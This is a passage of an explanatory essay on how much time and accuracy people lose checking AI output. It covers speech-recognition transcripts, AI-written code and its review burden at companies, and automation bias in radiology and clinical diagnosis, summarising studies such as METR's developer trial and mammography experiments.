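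That figure counts the words people changed. It leaves out the errors they missed, so it is not a word error rate and does not directly contradict Gaur's 30%. Edited passages still had an error rate of 13.1%, which was too high for Gaur to have accepted them, although they were harder than average. Some of the time saved by editing therefore came from lower accuracy. The software had also picked out short, doubtful passages in advance, which spared people much of the search for errors, whereas Gaur's workers had to search a full minute of speech.

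People missed more errors when a draft contained more of them. Retyping reduced this problem, probably because it forced people to attend to every word. It gave more accurate results than editing once the draft's error rate passed 20–30%, but it was also much slower, so it suits passages where accuracy matters more than speed. *BeParrot* (Arakawa, Yakura and Goto) cites both experiments as evidence that a draft needs an error rate below 30% for editing to work well. But Gaur's threshold is based on how long the work takes, while the similar figure from Sperber and colleagues is based on which method leaves fewer errors.

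More surprisingly, people who transcribed from scratch left more errors than the recogniser had made. Much of this was due to the crowd workers, who could not beat the recogniser's accuracy without seeing its draft, but several of the best transcribers also did better with a draft. A draft can help people make out speech they would otherwise mishear, though it can also lead them to accept some of its mistakes.

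### Different transcribers and different tools

The threshold also depends on who is editing. *Automated speech tools for helping communities process restricted-access corpora for language revival* (2022) reports that transcribing the English in a half-hour recording that also contained another language took 59 minutes with a machine draft and 92 minutes without one. Drafts with a 36% error rate took about as long to correct as more accurate ones. The transcribers had already spent nearly 40 hours correcting the same speaker's English, so they could probably guess many of the words that the recogniser got wrong.

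Fast typists gain less from a draft. Sperber and colleagues cite research by Akita and colleagues in which professional stenographers preferred to type from scratch once the error rate exceeded 25%. This finding concerns preference rather than measured time, but it matches what the break-even formula predicts for fast workers.

*A Recorded Debating Dataset* (2017) reports that correcting a speech recognition draft can take half as long as transcribing from scratch, with similar quality, but warns that an inexperienced or careless transcriber may leave errors in. The time estimate comes from the researchers' practical experience, not a controlled comparison.

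When the recording is unclear, a transcriber can also repeat what she hears to a recogniser and correct the new draft. Broadcasters make live subtitles this way, but it takes practice. Czech Television gives its staff 75 hours of training. The tool BeParrot helps beginners by slowing the recording when they struggle and showing them which sounds the recogniser gets wrong. In a study with 60 crowd workers, people using it transcribed unclear Japanese speech 32.2% faster than with ordinary editing, without losing accuracy. However, ordinary editing is a weak comparison, because typing from scratch may already be faster when speech is unclear.

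A tool can also make errors easier to locate. In *Using Keyword Spotting to Help Humans Correct Captioning Faster*, Gaur, Metze and colleagues (2015) let viewers type the right word, and the software worked out where it belonged in the captions.

### Reading a faulty transcript while listening

People reading live captions can't pause the speaker to work out what a wrong word should have been. Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Automated Transcription Quality on Non-native Speakers' Comprehension*, tested how much error such readers can tolerate. Chinese university students watched short English videos and answered questions about them, sometimes with captions and sometimes without.

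In a pilot, six people understood less with captions that had a 35% error rate than with no captions, and half of them said the errors were distracting enough to get in the way. Six people are too few to establish that such captions reduce understanding. The main experiments, with 24 students each, tested more accurate captions. At a 20% error rate, students scored slightly higher than without captions, though the difference could be due to chance. At 10%, they scored significantly higher than without captions, but not as high as with perfect captions.

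The students rated the captions with a 20% error rate positively, even though those captions did not clearly improve their understanding or their confidence in their answers.

Readers who can pause and replay the speech can probably use worse transcripts. Powell and Blodgett, in *The Use of Machine-Generated Transcripts During Human Translation*, gave 108 people up to 50 minutes to translate each two-minute news clip from Mandarin or Arabic. The transcripts had error rates of up to 30%. Non-native speakers of Mandarin averaged about 46 without a transcript and 38 with one they could click to replay the audio, on a score that combined mistakes and time (lower is better). The gain for non-native speakers of Arabic could be due to chance. The transcripts did not reliably help or hurt native speakers of either language, probably because they could already understand the clips.

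Correcting captions live is harder still, because the editor has to listen, read and type before the speaker moves on. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) had 20 groups of three people correct the captions of a ten-minute German science video. The groups reduced the error rate from 9.3% to 6.2%. In a text of 1,381 words, that is about 43 fewer errors, or one fewer every 14 seconds with three people working at once.

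The editors took in less of the video. They answered 4 questions about it correctly on average, compared with 5.5 for people who just watched it, and rated their workload at 44 out of 100, compared with 13. More than half of the 60 editors said they could not follow the content at all. This is reasonable if the editors are there to help deaf viewers, who rated captions with 2% and 5% errors as significantly easier to understand than captions with 10%. It would be a poor arrangement for students correcting captions in a lecture they need to learn from.

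### Dictating instead of typing

People who dictate their own text know what they meant to say, so they can recognise errors more easily, but fixing those errors by voice can create more. In a 1999 experiment on dictation software, Karat and colleagues compared speech with the keyboard and studied how people corrected errors. *Speech error correction* (Larson and Mowatt, 2003) discusses that experiment and reports that 32% of corrections fix problems caused by an earlier correction. At that rate, 100 original errors require about 147 corrections.

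People can learn to avoid some of this work. Kraal et al. (2002) note in *Improving the user interface of dictation software* that long-term users in the 1999 research who began mixing speech with keyboard corrections produced correct text faster than novices. The experimenters may also have encouraged the novices to correct by voice, which would have made dictation look slower than it needed to be.

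Speaking is faster than typing, but correcting errors can make dictation slower overall. In 2004, Moore and colleagues, cited by Sperber and colleagues, pointed out that dictation was much slower than using a keyboard, counting the time spent correcting errors. Speech has done better in more recent research, at least on phones, where typing is slow. In a 2018 study by Ruan and colleagues, people entered short phrases almost 200% faster by speech than on a touchscreen.

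In *The Effects of Errors in Speech Transcription*, Bao, Ahmed and Stuerzlinger (2022) tested whether extra recognition errors slow people down. They secretly replaced a third of the recogniser's results with its second-best guess. People entered 116 words a minute with these errors and 120 without, but with only 12 participants, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Participants had only one chance to correct each phrase, which limited how much time they could lose to errors, so the result does not show that errors are harmless. The finished text had an error rate of about 30% with the added errors and 24% without them. That is too many mistakes for an email, and fixing them properly would have lowered both speeds.

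Clinicians have less freedom to leave errors in. In *Evaluating the Efficiency and Safety of Speech Recognition*, Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera (2018) repeated an experiment they had published the year before. In each, 35 emergency department clinicians in Sydney filled in electronic health records, sometimes with a keyboard and mouse and sometimes with speech recognition. Simple tasks had two steps, such as recording an assessment of the patient, and complex tasks had four.

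| | Keyboard and mouse | Speech recognition |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: simple task | 112 s | 131 s |
| First experiment: complex task | 170 s | 202 s |
| First experiment: errors (potentially major) | 32 (13) | 138 (50) |
| Second experiment: simple task | 126 s | 127 s |
| Second experiment: complex task | 192 s | 224 s |
| Second experiment: errors (potentially major) | 26 (9) | 137 (43) |

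The error counts in the table exclude typing mistakes such as missing full stops. Potentially major errors are those that could have seriously harmed a patient. Before the second experiment, the researchers updated the software and fixed problems that might have put speech recognition at a disadvantage. Speech was then no slower on simple tasks, but it was still 17% slower on complex ones and led to about five times as many errors.

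Misheard words only partly explain the results. In the second experiment, the researchers linked 98 of the errors made with speech recognition to the technology, a category that includes faulty connections between the speech software and the health record. Clinicians also used voice commands to move around the record, and in the first experiment some commands took them to the wrong place. The results therefore apply less well to radiologists dictating reports, a task in which Hodgson and colleagues say speech recognition can improve efficiency.

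A separate reviewer can remove most errors from dictated notes. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Speech-recognition software alone is too imprecise to rely upon* describes a study of 217 clinical notes in which the recogniser got 7.4% of words wrong. The error rate fell to 0.4% after a transcriptionist reviewed the notes, and to 0.3% by the time a doctor signed them. A full comparison with typing would also have to include the transcriptionist's time and the errors in typed notes.

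Newer clinical software drafts the note itself from the audio of a whole consultation, so the clinician has to check for more than misheard words. The draft can also omit a symptom or record advice that nobody gave. The word error rate does not measure these mistakes, so the 30% threshold and the results on dictation cannot settle whether such software helps. A fair trial would compare it with clinicians' usual way of writing notes and measure both the editing time and the errors in signed notes.

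### Who still gets poor drafts

Kuhn and colleagues write that current recognisers can reliably keep their error rate below 30%. The draft in their experiment had an error rate of 9.3%, typical of the ten recognisers they tried on a clearly spoken video. For speech like that, editing should usually be faster than typing from scratch. They note that accuracy can drop considerably with background noise, specialist vocabulary, some accents and languages for which developers have little training data.

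Even clear speech can produce a poor draft if the service is poorly suited to it. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026), in *Lost in Transcription*, tested seven popular services on short talks, using AI-generated voices with American and Indian accents. Google Meet did worst, with an average error rate of 31%, although the recordings had no background noise. Correcting its drafts would probably take at least as long as typing from scratch. Kadoma and colleagues also cite earlier research in which commercial recognisers made more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers, even when both groups said the same phrases.

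An average error rate can hide these differences. If a recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for five people in a meeting and 35% wrong for the sixth, and all six say the same number of words, the average is 10%. An organiser who sees only the average would have someone edit the whole transcript, even though typing the sixth person's words from scratch would be quicker.

Uncorrected errors can also hurt the speaker. Kadoma and colleagues showed 207 Americans talks with either accurate subtitles or faulty ones from Google Meet. Faulty subtitles lowered viewers' average rating of the speaker from about 3.9 to 3.5 out of 5 and made them think less of the content. The drop was similar for the two accents tested, but people whose accents cause more errors would experience it more often. No group watched without subtitles, so the experiment did not test whether faulty subtitles were worse than none.

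Testing a recogniser on a particular speaker takes little effort. At 135 words a minute, the pace of the German video, a one-minute sample would contain about 14 errors at a 10% error rate and about 41 at 30%. That difference is large enough to tell a draft worth editing from one that probably isn't, if the sample has the same speaker, microphone and room as the rest of the recording.

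## The burden of checking AI-written code

A programmer checking AI-written code often has nothing to compare it with, unlike an editor who can check a transcript against the recording. Running the code catches the many errors that make a program stop, but others let it run and give wrong results. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and an assistant writes code that gives it only on orders above £50. The program is wrong only for orders of exactly £50. To find the mistake, a programmer has to know the shop's rule, read the line closely and think of the one case where it fails.

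A programmer who writes a line of code herself thinks about the rule it must follow as she types. With AI-written code, she has to work out what the code does and then decide whether that is what the project needs. That may depend on other files, or on a decision that nobody wrote down.

### How programmers spend their time with code suggestions

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, measured how long this checking takes. They studied GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code in grey text whenever a programmer paused. Twenty-one people spent up to 20 minutes on a programming task, then watched a recording of their screen and labelled each short stretch with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code or waiting for a suggestion.

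Checking Copilot's suggestions took 22% of the average session, more than any other activity. Writing new code took 14%. People also spent time wording prompts, waiting for suggestions and editing them. Activities that exist only because of Copilot took 51.5% of the session in total.

Copilot showed each person about 49 suggestions, one every 15 seconds, and people accepted 34% of them. That works out to about ten seconds of checking per accepted suggestion.

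Some of the checking happened after people accepted a suggestion. Copilot often suggested code one line at a time, and a line could refer to a function Copilot had not yet written, so people accepted several lines to see where they led. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted without a proper check, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. A company that counts accepted suggestions as time saved would miss this later work.

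The study had no group without Copilot, so it can't show whether Copilot slowed the participants down. Some of the time they spent checking code probably replaced thinking they would have done while writing it themselves. Eleven of the 21 participants had also never used Copilot before.

### A trial on developers' own projects

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR directly compared work with and without AI. They recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

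Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and models such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best available in early 2025. They could ignore the AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help.

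| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026), so the true delay in this setting could have been anywhere from trivial to serious.

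The developers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but they believed it had taken 80. Their forecasts still correlated with the actual times, about as strongly for tasks with AI (0.64) as for tasks without it (0.59). They also had some sense of where AI would be useful, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they had predicted the biggest savings. But they wrongly believed that it saved time on the other tasks.

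This mistake helps explain how an optional tool can make people slower. A developer who knew that AI was slowing her down could have stopped using it. Some may have had other reasons to continue, since several found that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended.

### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes, using screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five:

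- The developers were too optimistic about AI.
- They knew their projects very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's code was often not good enough.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects.

The evidence was unclear for ten other possible causes and suggested that six more did not contribute. The comparisons used small numbers of tasks, so even the five causes the evidence supported are plausible explanations that still need testing.

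The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the pieces of code that Cursor generated. All of them said they had to modify AI-written code, 56% said it often needed major changes, and 75% said they read every line of it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the code and writing the solution himself.

On tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting for it. In the 119-minute task, that is about 11 minutes of review and cleanup and 5 minutes of waiting. Checking was therefore a large part of the extra work, but developers also spent time writing prompts and were idle for a larger share of their time. They saved some time on writing code and looking things up, but not enough to offset the added time.

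AI slowed the developers down more on kinds of work they had done before and on tasks they could do from memory, as the break-even formula predicts for fast workers. On unfamiliar work, AI could supply knowledge they lacked. One developer using a tool for the first time thought the work would have taken three hours longer without AI, although the developers' estimates of their own time savings were unreliable.

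Long experience also gave the developers knowledge that the AI lacked. One explained that a particular line of code had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility (the new version still had to work with something older), and that the model would miss this. An assistant could remove such a line and leave code that looks tidier and passes a quick test, and only someone who remembered why the line was there would notice the problem.

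### How far to trust the slowdown

Sixteen developers are a small sample, and the interval widens somewhat if it accounts for chance in which developers were selected. But 75% of them were slower with AI, so the slowdown did not come from one or two people. It also appears under different methods of calculation. Comparing simple averages gives a slowdown of 34%, which Becker and colleagues reduced to 19% because the tasks done with AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts.

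Lack of practice is a more serious objection, because only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. But AI slowed those who had used it about as much as those who had not, and the developers did not clearly improve over their first 50 hours with it. Initially, only one developer was known to have more than 50 hours of experience, and that person seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. Another developer later corrected their reported experience to over 100 hours. Including that person's tasks brought the estimated effect for experienced users to roughly zero, but two people are too few to establish how much long practice helps.

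The participants may also have been unusual. Developers who rely heavily on AI had a reason not to take part, since they would have had to work without it on half of their tasks.

The longer times look like a real loss, rather than time spent on better or more extensive work. The projects' usual reviewers checked the changes, and the researchers saw no obvious difference in quality. The developers wrote 47% more code with AI, relative to the expected length of the task, but this difference could be due to chance. Developers who said that AI had led them to do more than the task required were slowed down less than the others, which suggests that extra work was not the main cause of the slowdown.

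That loss applies to early-2025 tools and to people working on code they knew very well. Becker and colleagues warn against extending it to other developers or later models. METR's follow-up suggests that newer tools speed developers up, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain because many developers refused to work without AI.

### Why other trials found gains

Most earlier trials had found that AI made programmers faster. In one by Peng and colleagues, which Mozannar and colleagues describe, 95 people wrote a simple web server, and those with Copilot finished in about 56% less time. Participants could check their code by running automatic tests that came with the task. They also started from scratch, so the code did not have to fit into an existing project. Because many people have written such servers, the model's training data probably included similar code.

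AI assistance did not always help, even with small tasks. Mozannar and colleagues also describe an experiment by Vaithilingam and colleagues in which 24 people did not save a significant amount of time with Copilot but still preferred to use it.

Three studies of ordinary programming work found that developers with AI produced 26% to 55% more. The studies measured output in lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (proposed changes that other developers can review before they become part of a project). Becker and colleagues point out that these counts can rise without a gain in productivity. An assistant may use 20 lines where a person would use 10, and a developer can split one pull request into two. Their trial avoided this problem because the developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it.

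Experience has less predictable effects. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 developers. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but more experienced ones gained most from it. This seems to conflict with the METR trial. A possible explanation is that general skill makes checking faster, while long familiarity with a project makes unaided work faster. If so, skilled programmers working on unfamiliar projects would gain the most, but METR studied skilled programmers working on their own projects.

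*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026, supports the idea that the project matters more than seniority. After developers started using AI, they submitted 44% more pull requests in projects created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. The gains did not differ significantly between junior and senior engineers. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so their age may not be the reason for the larger increase.

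### What agents can do now

In the METR trial, developers mostly asked the AI for a change and then checked it. Since then, many have moved to agents, which take on a whole task, edit files, run the program and try to fix what fails.

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025, during the trial, that length was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November 2026 with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

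A 50% success rate on tasks that long can save a lot of time. Even if every failure means starting again, the developer saves time on average when requesting and checking the work takes less than about 20 hours, or half a working week. Reviewing a week's work will often take less than that. The slowdown in the METR trial is therefore a poor guide to what happens when someone gives a current agent a well-defined task, but the saving still depends on the developer being able to tell which attempts succeeded.

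Agents do worse when success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff found none of the designs useful. People still have to decide what is worth building and whether the result is good enough, and agents give them more results to judge.

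### How the work moves to reviewers

At the company He and colleagues studied, code came to arrive faster than people could read it. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers had been submitting about 21 a month each. By April 2026 they were submitting 44, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

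AI use probably explains only part of the doubling. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company, He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised output by about 46%. Some of their other methods gave smaller figures. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised trial would be.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more people were writing code, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount of code per reviewer rose even more.

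| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

As the number of pull requests grew, the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total also roughly tripled, the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

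After allowing for size, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to approval than other changes by the same developer in the same month. Reviewers also wrote about 9% more comments on them. Developers may have used AI for more complicated changes, which would explain some of the difference.

When one person writes code and another reviews it, the writer can save time by using AI while the team as a whole loses time. If AI saves her 30 minutes but two reviewers each need 20 minutes more, the team loses ten minutes. She has little reason to notice, because her own work went faster and the company's target counts only pull requests. The problem gets worse if she passes on code she hasn't read carefully, since the reviewers then have to do the checking she skipped.

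This company produced far more code with AI, but He and colleagues did not measure the value of that code or the total time people spent on it. The study therefore doesn't show that the company was worse off with AI.

### More code, but fewer finished products than expected

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked what happened to the extra code. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work on their own.

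| What they counted | Increase after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Saved changes (commits) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Developers wrote about 17 times as much code but released only 30% more versions of their software. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the work people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases, limits how much of the extra code gets finished.

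Their model treats each stage of development as a combination of output from the previous stage and human effort. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between the two, which means that more code is a poor replacement for human effort. For example, suppose that code *C* and effort *E* count equally at one stage, and that both start at 1. With this elasticity, the output of the stage is

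1 / ∛(½*C*⁻³ + ½*E*⁻³)

If effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. At that point, a faster code generator would add almost nothing, but helping people check and finish more code would still raise output.

The estimate doesn't separate checking from other human work. Deciding what to build, designing it and preparing it for customers could limit releases just as much. Counting releases may also understate the gain, because each one can contain more improvements than before. Quartz (2026) notes that some of the gap may be a delay, since people may release code weeks or months after writing it.

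Demirer and colleagues also checked whether the extra software was reaching users. More new apps appeared in most of the four online stores they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. Many of the additional apps may not have been very good, or users may not have found them yet. Counting the code developers write greatly overstates how much they gain from AI, though neither result shows that they did worse with it than without it.

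### Whether tests and AI reviewers can help

Automatic tests are the easiest way to reduce the burden of checking. A test runs part of a program and compares the result with the right answer, often in seconds. An agent can run the tests and fix its mistakes before anyone reads the code, so reviewers don't spend time on obvious failures.

But tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. A test of the free-delivery code with orders of £20 and £80 would pass, because the code fails only at £50. If an agent misread the shop's rule and wrote both the code and the tests, it might even include a test that passes only if the code charges for delivery on a £50 order.

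Code can also pass its tests and still need more work. Becker and colleagues found in early experiments that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the main part of a task working, but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it. Success rates based on automatic tests therefore overstate how much of an agent's work a reviewer could accept unchanged.

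AI reviewers can look for problems that no test covers, and the evidence from He and colleagues is mildly encouraging. As AI reviews replaced some human ones, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. But these measures don't capture undiscovered faults or code that works but is hard to maintain. The study also did not compare similar changes with and without an AI review, so it cannot show how many faults the AI reviewers caught.

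Data from a wider group of companies are less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites figures from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking developers' work. Among 22,000 developers, individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster. Bugs per developer could rise because each developer writes more code. The increase in incidents per pull request is stronger evidence of a problem, although larger pull requests could explain part of it.

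An AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code, especially if both use the same model. Its approval would then make people more confident in the code without protecting them much from faults. Reviewers that raise many false alarms could also cause alert fatigue. A company could measure both problems by planting known faults in some changes and counting how many the AI reviewer finds and how often it objects to correct code.

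Human review also spreads knowledge of the code among the people who will have to change it later, which AI review does not do. If nobody has read the code closely, the next developer to work on it has to reconstruct its reasoning from scratch, perhaps during an emergency. This extra work may turn out to be small. In a controlled experiment cited by He and colleagues, developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI help than code written without it. But the original developers in that experiment had worked on the code themselves, whereas an agent can now write a change that another AI approves before any person has read it.

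## Wrong advice that experts accept

At the company with too much code to review, many changes had no human reviewer. But an expert can also miss an assistant's error in a case she examines closely, including one she would have judged correctly without help. This can result from automation bias, which takes two forms. A radiologist may report a tumour because the software marked a harmless spot, or overlook a tumour because the software marked nothing. A radiologist who is good at rejecting false marks may still miss tumours that the software didn't mark.

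### How an error gets through

People who see advice before forming a view tend to start from it and look for evidence that fits. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" at the top of the screen looks for signs of pneumonia, and may not ask what else could explain the patient's breathlessness. If she had already settled on heart failure, she would at least have noticed the disagreement.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

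People also check less when an assistant is usually right, partly because they expect to find fewer errors. Even when they try to find errors, they may search less well. Wolfe, a Harvard vision researcher quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), notes that people reading medical images miss a larger share of cases as the disease becomes rarer.

A more reliable assistant can therefore make fewer errors while each one is more likely to go uncaught. Suppose an assistant makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and its user catches 80, leaving 20 in the finished work. A better assistant makes ten errors in the same cases and she catches four, leaving six. Her work has improved, although she now catches 40% of the errors instead of 80%. Even if she stopped checking altogether, only ten errors would remain. But a very careful user who caught 95 of the original 100 errors would have left only five, so if she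 stopped checking the better assistant, her finished work would contain twice as many errors as before.

Checking also fails when the person and the software misread the same evidence. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a tumour at 50% before she sees an X-ray, and a shadow on it raises her estimate to 80%, or odds of four to one. The software also gives 80%. Together, the two estimates would justify 94%, or odds of 16 to one, if the software had used separate evidence, but still only 80% if it had used the same shadow. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues made this kind of mistake, counting the same evidence twice, while also giving the AI too little weight. An expert can therefore neglect useful advice and still be too reassured when the AI's estimate matches her own.

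### Following wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) measured how far radiologists follow wrong ratings. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating from a simulated AI system that the radiologists believed was real. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

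| Readers | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). They resisted the AI's wrong ratings better than the less experienced radiologists did, but still got more than half of those cases wrong.

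Nobody rated the mammograms unaided, so the experiment cannot show whether the radiologists would have done better alone. It does allow a rough calculation. If inexperienced readers would get 70% right alone, a system would have to be right in about 84% of cases before it helped them. If very experienced readers would get 80% right alone, it would have to be right in about 94%. Experts are harder to mislead, but they also have less to gain from correct advice. (The calculation assumes that people would respond in the same way to a system with a different error rate.)

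Experience protected readers more in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in blood vessels) with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when working alone and 23% with the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group had only about three people, so the contrast with the mammogram experiment may be due to chance.

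An experiment measures harm more directly when it also tests people without AI. For *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) recruited clinicians at hospitals in 13 American states. HealthDay (2023) reports that the clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Two of the descriptions came without AI predictions, to establish how accurate the clinicians were on their own.

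Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. The loss from one case with the biased model is therefore larger than the gain from two cases with the standard one. A hospital's clinicians would be more accurate without any predictions if more than about 28% of those they saw were as bad as the biased model's and the rest were as good as the standard model's.

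Language models can do similar damage in other professions. Lijo took his figures from a consulting experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in which access to GPT-4 and some training in prompting lowered accuracy by more than 24 points. The result shows how much harm a persuasive wrong answer can do, but a user could still benefit overall if the model handles many of their tasks well.

Doctors also follow wrong advice when they are free to ignore it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the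 doctors in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for the quality of their reasoning, and those with the flawed version scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, averaged over all six cases. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no unaided group, so doctors with the flawed advice may still have done as well as they would have alone. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the loss.

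Experts may also reject correct advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, fifty American doctors worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impressions, or written poor prompts, but they did not test either explanation.

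These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Doctors using current models will see fewer errors, but they will not necessarily catch a larger share of them.

### Overlooking what the software leaves unmarked

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested both forms of automation bias in the same people. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they examined the same cases with commercial software that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy women in whom it marked something.

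On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. An eye tracker showed that they also looked at fewer points per second on these images, 0.44 compared with 0.47. This change is small relative to the fall in detection, so the readers may also have seen some tumours and dismissed them because the software had not marked them.

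False marks had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women with the software, compared with 21% without it. The 21% rate means that most of these images also looked suspicious to readers working alone, so people and software were misreading the same evidence. The software also scored how suspicious each mark was, which may have helped. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy woman whose images had three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on her images when working alone, but only two did with the software.

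Reading the marks also took time. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds when the software showed no marks to 34 seconds when it showed four or more, although images with many marks may be harder to read anyway.

The fall from 71% to 39% applies only to cancers the software missed, so it is not the software's net effect. If we treat the medians as averages, each reader missed about 4.5 more of those 14 cancers with the software. To offset this, the software would have had to raise detection of the 26 cancers it marked by 17 percentage points. The required gain is this large because the software missed 35% of the cancers in this test set. If it had missed only 10%, a gain of less than four points on the cancers it marked would have been enough.

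Software can produce such gains by directing attention to the right places. An earlier eye-tracking study, described in a press release by RSNA (2025), found that AI support improved cancer detection and helped radiologists focus more on suspicious areas. If radiologists look where the software marks, they will detect more of the cancers it finds but fewer of those it misses, so the net effect depends on how many it misses.

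### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on that balance comes from a randomised trial of 105,934 women who attended screening in southwest Sweden in 2021 and 2022. For half of them, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe. For the other half, software called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it.

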